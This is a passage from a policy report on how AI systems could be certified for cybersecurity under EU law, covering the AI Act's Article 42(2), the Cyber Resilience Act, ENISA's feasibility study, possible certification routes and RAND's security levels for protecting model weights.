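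An international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, is already available. The Serbian standards institute's entry for it, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. The standard provides guidance on threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to the abstract in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*. An assessor could use it as a checklist of threats that the clinic should have considered, but guidance alone is a weak basis for a pass or fail decision. ISO has also drafted guidance on privacy risks in AI systems, which would be relevant to the patients' records.

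ETSI adopted its baseline standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. It distinguishes requirements from recommendations, so an assessor has to read the verbs carefully:

| What ETSI expects | Status | What the assessor could ask the clinic for |
|---|---|---|
| Test every released system as part of a security assessment | Required | Test reports for the version on sale |
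| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Required | The clinic's own results for any model it adopted |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommended | The testers' contract and qualifications |
| Ensure that cloud contracts support the security requirements | Recommended | The contract with the training platform |
| Repeat the tests after major updates | Recommended | Results for each major version |

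A clinic could therefore meet all the requirements without hiring an outside tester. The standard also sets no pass mark, so an assessor can confirm that the clinic tested its tool but not that the results were good enough. ETSI refers assessors to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against these provisions.

A protection profile for medical image classifiers could supply the missing numbers. It would specify which images to test, how large the alterations may be, how many attempts an attacker gets and what attack success rate is acceptable. Doctors and insurers would have to help write it, because a security laboratory cannot judge how much harm a false diagnosis does.

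## Legal and institutional routes to certificates for AI systems

A certificate for a clinic's AI X-ray tool would be more useful if authorities had to accept it as proof of legal compliance. Article 42(2) of the AI Act makes this possible, but only for the Act's cybersecurity requirements, and no European certification scheme yet contains requirements written for AI.

### What Article 42(2) covers

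According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, an official online copy of the provision, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or a statement of conformity under a scheme based on the Cybersecurity Act, and if the EU has published the scheme's reference in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate or statement covers those requirements.

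Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software to banks and has it certified under EUCC. If the security target covers logins, encrypted storage and updates, the presumption of conformity extends to those functions, but not to poisoned training data or to applicants who have learned which false entries raise their score. The company would need other evidence of protection against these attacks, such as its own test reports.

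Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, which a certificate does not prove. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the presumption does not cover either requirement. Software that wrongly rejected half of all reliable borrowers could therefore keep its presumption of cybersecurity. The company would also have to meet the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management, training data and human oversight.

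EUCC seems to meet the formal conditions, because the Commission has adopted it and published the regulation in the Official Journal. Common Criteria has no ready-made requirements against data poisoning or adversarial examples, but vendors can write their own and add them to a security target. A useful EUCC certificate for a high-risk AI system is therefore already legally possible, although nobody appears to have obtained one.

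Article 42(2) gives a manufacturer's own statement of conformity the same effect as a certificate. This makes no difference yet because EUCC prohibits self-assessment. If a future AI scheme allowed self-assessment, a company could shift the burden of proof to the authorities by issuing its own statement. That would be cheap for small companies, but it seems too generous for systems that the law classifies as high-risk.

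### The path through the Cyber Resilience Act

Many AI systems are also digital products under the Cyber Resilience Act. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out how their manufacturers can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 without a certificate:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes, such as its handling of vulnerabilities, meet the requirements for processes.
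- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, the manufacturer still has to show compliance with Article 15. It does not have to prepare a second set of documents, but it still has to test for AI-specific attacks. According to the preamble, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as relevant risks to fundamental rights.

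The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws. For most of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, this means an internal check. Independent assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. A credit-scoring company can therefore declare compliance itself instead of paying for a certificate, and it will probably do so unless banks ask for the certificate.

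The Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for products it treats as important or critical. Suppose EFR's smart meter gateway included an AI system that disconnected some households to prevent a wider power cut. The AI Act would probably class this system as high-risk but still let EFR assess it internally. However, the gateway is a critical product, so its cybersecurity would need a European certificate if the Commission required one, and otherwise an independent assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act. An AI system could therefore reach an EUCC laboratory under existing law, even without a certification scheme for AI.

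The Commission may later issue guidance on how the two laws interact, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance would be most helpful if it specified what a declaration must contain to demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires.

### New dates for high-risk systems

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also copied the link with the Cyber Resilience Act into Article 42 of the AI Act as a new third paragraph, without changing how the two laws interact.

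| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 42, including the new paragraph |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk AI covered by certain product laws, such as the one on medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities |

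The postponement is 16 months for Annex III and a year for the product laws. It does not affect Article 42, so the rule on how to prove compliance now applies before the requirement itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) confirms the August 2026 date for the new paragraph. The credit-scoring company will have to comply with Article 15 only nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply, so in practice it has to prepare for both laws at once.

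Two other provisions could reduce the demand for certificates. The first concerns systems already on the market. If the clinic sells its first X-ray tool before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements, including those to security. The regulation's preamble does not settle whether retraining an AI model counts as a change of design.

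The second provision requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act. Parts of Articles 9 to 15 could then stop applying to certain products. If the Commission decided this for the cybersecurity of medical devices, the clinic would have little need for Article 42(2).

### ENISA's feasibility study

Since 2023, ENISA has been examining whether and how the EU could certify the cybersecurity of AI. Its *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023) announced preliminary observations for a conference in Athens that May. The agency set up a group drawn from its existing working groups, the Commission, member states and standards bodies. It based the study on use cases, the first being a clinic's osteoporosis tool.

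#### The X-ray tool as a legal case

ENISA first considered which laws apply. If the tool is a medical device that needs an independent conformity assessment, it would fall under both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. It would not fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the clinic could not use the route in that Act's Article 12. The cloud platform on which the clinic trained the tool is in principle outside the AI Act.

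The next step is a risk assessment, for which ENISA adapted a method it had developed for sectors of the economy. The assessor lists what needs protection, such as the trained model, and takes AI-specific threats from ISO/IEC 27090 and conventional ones from ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on managing security risks. The assessor then estimates the consequences of each attack, its likelihood and the attack potential.

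In the insurance fraud described in the previous section, the attack through an imitation of the tool required only enhanced-basic attack potential. If the assessor considered such fraudsters likely, the tool would need at least AVA_VAN.3, so the method can turn a vague worry about fraud into a requirement that a laboratory can test.

EUCS, the certification option that ENISA listed, would work best if the clinic offered its tool as a cloud service, because the certificate could then cover the tool itself. If the clinic delivered software for other clinics to install, an EUCS certificate could cover only the training platform. The clinic could use that certificate as evidence about its supplier, but not for the presumption in Article 42(2), which requires a certificate for the high-risk system. Neither certificate is available while EUCS remains a draft. ENISA also identified retraining,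 the overlap between medical and AI law, and the supply chain as difficulties in this case.

#### Preliminary results and an unfinished ending

In January 2025, ENISA expert Corina Pascu presented preliminary results. Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, listed these prerequisites for covering AI systems:

- extend EUCC and EUCS with requirements specific to AI
- design products so that different certificates can be combined
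- write standards for organisations that cover threats to AI
- develop evaluation standards for machine learning
- provide guidance on assessing the risks of particular AI systems

The extension would add functional and assurance requirements and protection profiles to EUCC, and extension profiles to EUCS. Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, not a complete AI scheme. The use cases differed in legal requirements, risks, operating environments and evaluation activities, so there is good reason to doubt that one set of detailed requirements could suit all AI systems.

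ENISA planned to publish the report and open a consultation in the first quarter of 2025, but it does not appear to have published a final version. The Commission does not appear to have asked for an AI scheme either. In ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the management board's review of certification work covers digital identity wallets, EUCC and a candidate 5G scheme that the agency has submitted to the Commission. The summary adds managed security services, but neither the review nor the summary mentions an AI scheme.

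The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, does not mention certification, which is surprising after ENISA's encouraging results. The Commission may have had more urgent concerns, since most of the plan deals with attackers who use AI and with getting European defenders access to the best models. The plan promises a European capacity for evaluating AI models from 2027, but the Commission specifies that this will not be a conformity assessment body. Its reports could help developers comply with the AI Act, but they would not be certificates.

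### Four routes

The EU could extend EUCC to AI systems, add an AI extension profile to another scheme, create a separate AI scheme, or certify the developer's cyber posture. Certifying cyber posture depends on the proposed Cybersecurity Act 2, as do extension profiles in the form the Commission has proposed.

| Route | What the certificate covers | Effect under Article 42(2) | Updates | Who could test |
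|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended EUCC | One version of a product, including its model | Yes, as far as the security target covers Article 15 | Certified patch procedure or re-evaluation | EUCC laboratories with AI specialists |
| AI extension profile | A cloud service, for example, with its AI functions | Probably, if the certificate covers the high-risk system | According to the main scheme | The main scheme's assessors, with AI specialists |
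| Separate AI scheme | An AI system with its data, model and tools | Yes, potentially for every attack in Article 15(5) | Rules written for retraining | Newly accredited laboratories |
| Posture certificate | The developer's organisation | None under the current wording | Continuous checks of the organisation | Security auditors |

#### Extending EUCC

EUCC already has laboratories, supervisors and a way to rate attacks, and every member state must recognise its certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers could write a protection profile for medical image classifiers without waiting for a new EU law. The profile could include a functional requirement to reject images without a valid signature and an assurance requirement to check where the training data came from. Vendors could then use the profile voluntarily while the people who wrote it learned from the first evaluations.

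EUCC's rules would still be poorly suited to frequent retraining and to attacks that occasionally succeed. The profile could define an acceptable success rate for attacks, as in the 1% claim for the X-ray tool, but certification bodies might disagree about whether Common Criteria permits this. They would need a binding common interpretation before two laboratories could reach comparable results.

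#### Adding an AI profile to another scheme

Customers use many AI systems as cloud services, so it makes sense to add AI requirements to cloud service certificates. If a company runs ten AI services on one platform, assessors could examine its buildings, staff and servers once and test only the AI functions separately. The company could also add a new service without having the whole platform assessed again.

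In 2021, Germany's BSI published something similar in AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services that builds on its general cloud catalogue, C5. Auditors check matters such as robustness, data quality and bias, and write a report for the provider's customers. AIC4 shows that an AI module can build on an ordinary cloud audit, but it is only a partial model. It produces an audit report rather than a European certificate, so it has no effect under Article 42(2).

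An extension profile is useful only if there is a scheme to extend, and governments have failed to agree on the cloud scheme. Buyers could also misunderstand the result, because an extension profile has no assurance level of its own. A service could have a certificate at level "high" for its servers and a much less demanding check of its AI model, but buyers might assume that "high" applied to both. The certificate should therefore state the depth of the AI tests separately.

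#### Creating a separate scheme

A new scheme could start from how AI systems fail. It could set limits for success rates, require testing with adaptive attacks and specify which kinds of retraining call for new tests. It could also cover every attack in Article 15(5), as well as prompt injection, so that a provider would know exactly how much of the law its certificate covered.

Such a scheme would arrive late. If the Commission requested it in January 2027 and it took as long as EUCC, the Commission would adopt it in August 2031 and vendors could use it from September 2032. Even under the proposed 12-month target, ENISA would deliver its draft in January 2028, after the requirements for credit scoring begin to apply. An AI scheme could also take longer than EUCC, which built on an established international standard and experienced laboratories.

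A rushed scheme could do lasting damage, because developers would optimise their systems for whatever test the Commission wrote into law, and changing that test would require the slow committee procedure. It would be better to try out requirements in EUCC protection profiles first and create a separate scheme only if they prove impossible to fit into Common Criteria.

#### Certifying the developer

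Some of the most important protections for AI systems are the developer's internal procedures. Evaluators cannot tell from a finished model whether an employee could have altered the training data or copied the weights. An assessor who visits the developer can check who has access to the data, how the company approves new models and whether anyone would notice an intruder. A certificate covering these procedures would also remain valid when the developer released a new version, provided the company kept following them.

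ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is a partial model for this route. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses their risks and assigns responsibility for them. Certification bodies already certify organisations against it. But the standard covers more than security, and the certificate does not show that any particular model has resisted an attack.

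A well-run company can still sell a vulnerable model. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences designed by competent researchers, and most of the defences failed against attacks adapted to them. A certificate for the researchers' working methods would not have revealed these weaknesses. Article 42(2) applies to certified AI systems, so a certificate of a company's cyber posture could not provide the presumption of conformity unless lawmakers changed the text. They should not change it, because an authority that doubts whether a classifier resists altered images should not have to accept an audit of the company's access controls as evidence that it does.

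#### Who would do the testing?

All four routes require people who understand both AI and security evaluation. The AI Act has its own assessment bodies, and the Digital Omnibus lists codes for their areas of competence. A body that wanted to assess the X-ray tool would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for AI systems that process images. There is also a code for agents among the "emerging AI technologies". Bodies that already assess medical devices may assess high-risk AI in those devices under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

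These bodies are not automatically qualified to issue cybersecurity certificates, and an EUCC laboratory is not automatically authorized to assess compliance with the AI Act. A company might therefore have to explain the same system to two sets of assessors. Authorities could reduce this duplication by letting one laboratory qualify for both tasks and use the same test results for both.

The proposed rule on testing in Europe could be a further obstacle, because the European Commission acknowledges that most leading organisations that test AI models before release are outside the EU. If lawmakers applied the rule to AI before Europe had enough evaluators, providers could wait a long time for testing or have to use a less experienced laboratory. A temporary exception for foreign evaluators under European supervision would be better.

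### General-purpose models

The general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not need to be part of a high-risk system, so their developers cannot rely on Article 42(2). Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure (Springlex, 2024). According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, this protection should, where appropriate, cover a model's entire lifecycle.

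A code of practice explains what developers can do to comply. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's chapter on safety and security covers cyberattacks, physical security and insider threats, and aims to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. However, the European Parliament and Council note in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice do not provide a presumption of conformity, so developers that sign the code still bear the burden of proof.

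The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A certificate could give the Commission independent evidence about a developer's security, but it would have no special legal effect unless lawmakers provided for one.

#### RAND's security levels

"Adequate" is too vague for a certificate. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a more precise scale for protecting model weights. It consists of five levels, defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop:

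| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional attackers who look for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's scale resembles the AVA_VAN grades, which also describe an attacker. But AVA_VAN measures whether a product can resist attack, while RAND's levels cover everything around the weights, including the locks on the data centre and the employees who can copy files. The proposed law does not require posture certificates to be graded, but RAND's levels could provide the grades. For example, a certificate could state that a developer's protection of its weights meets SL3.

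Evaluators could test the lower levels fairly directly by hiring professionals to attempt a break-in or by giving a tester an ordinary employee's account. They cannot realistically imitate a state that spends years on one operation, bribes staff and tampers with hardware before delivery. A certificate for SL5 would therefore mainly confirm that the developer had taken the recommended measures, and its wording should differ from that of a certificate based on an attempted theft.

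#### The organisation or the model?

The duty in Article 55 suits posture certification better than product certification. Suppose a developer releases eight versions of its models in a year and each evaluation takes three months. Laboratories would need 24 months of work to certify them all, and several versions would be obsolete before their certificates arrived. The same staff, buildings and computers probably protect all eight versions, so one annual assessment of the organisation could cover them all.

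The main difficulty would be deciding what the assessment should cover. A developer may train its models in its own data centre and run them on the computers of two cloud companies. A certificate that covered only the developer's offices would be almost useless, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. The assessment would have to include every place that holds a usable copy. Developers that publish their weights need a different assessment, because theft is not a concern when anyone may download the weights. For these developers, assessors should concentrate on whether intruders could alter the model before its release.

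A posture certificate would also reveal little about jailbreaks or prompt injection, so laboratories should test the finished product for these weaknesses. This division fits Pascu's suggestion of combining certificates, with one covering how the developer protects the model and another covering how the finished product behaves under attack.

The second laboratory would still need information about the model. Under the AI Act as amended, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier on the necessary information and technical access, even if the model is a general-purpose one under a free and open-source licence. The agreement could require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and announce new versions before switching customers to them. A small clinic would have little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company.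 A standard contract, written together with the protection profile, would give it a better chance of getting what the laboratory needs.
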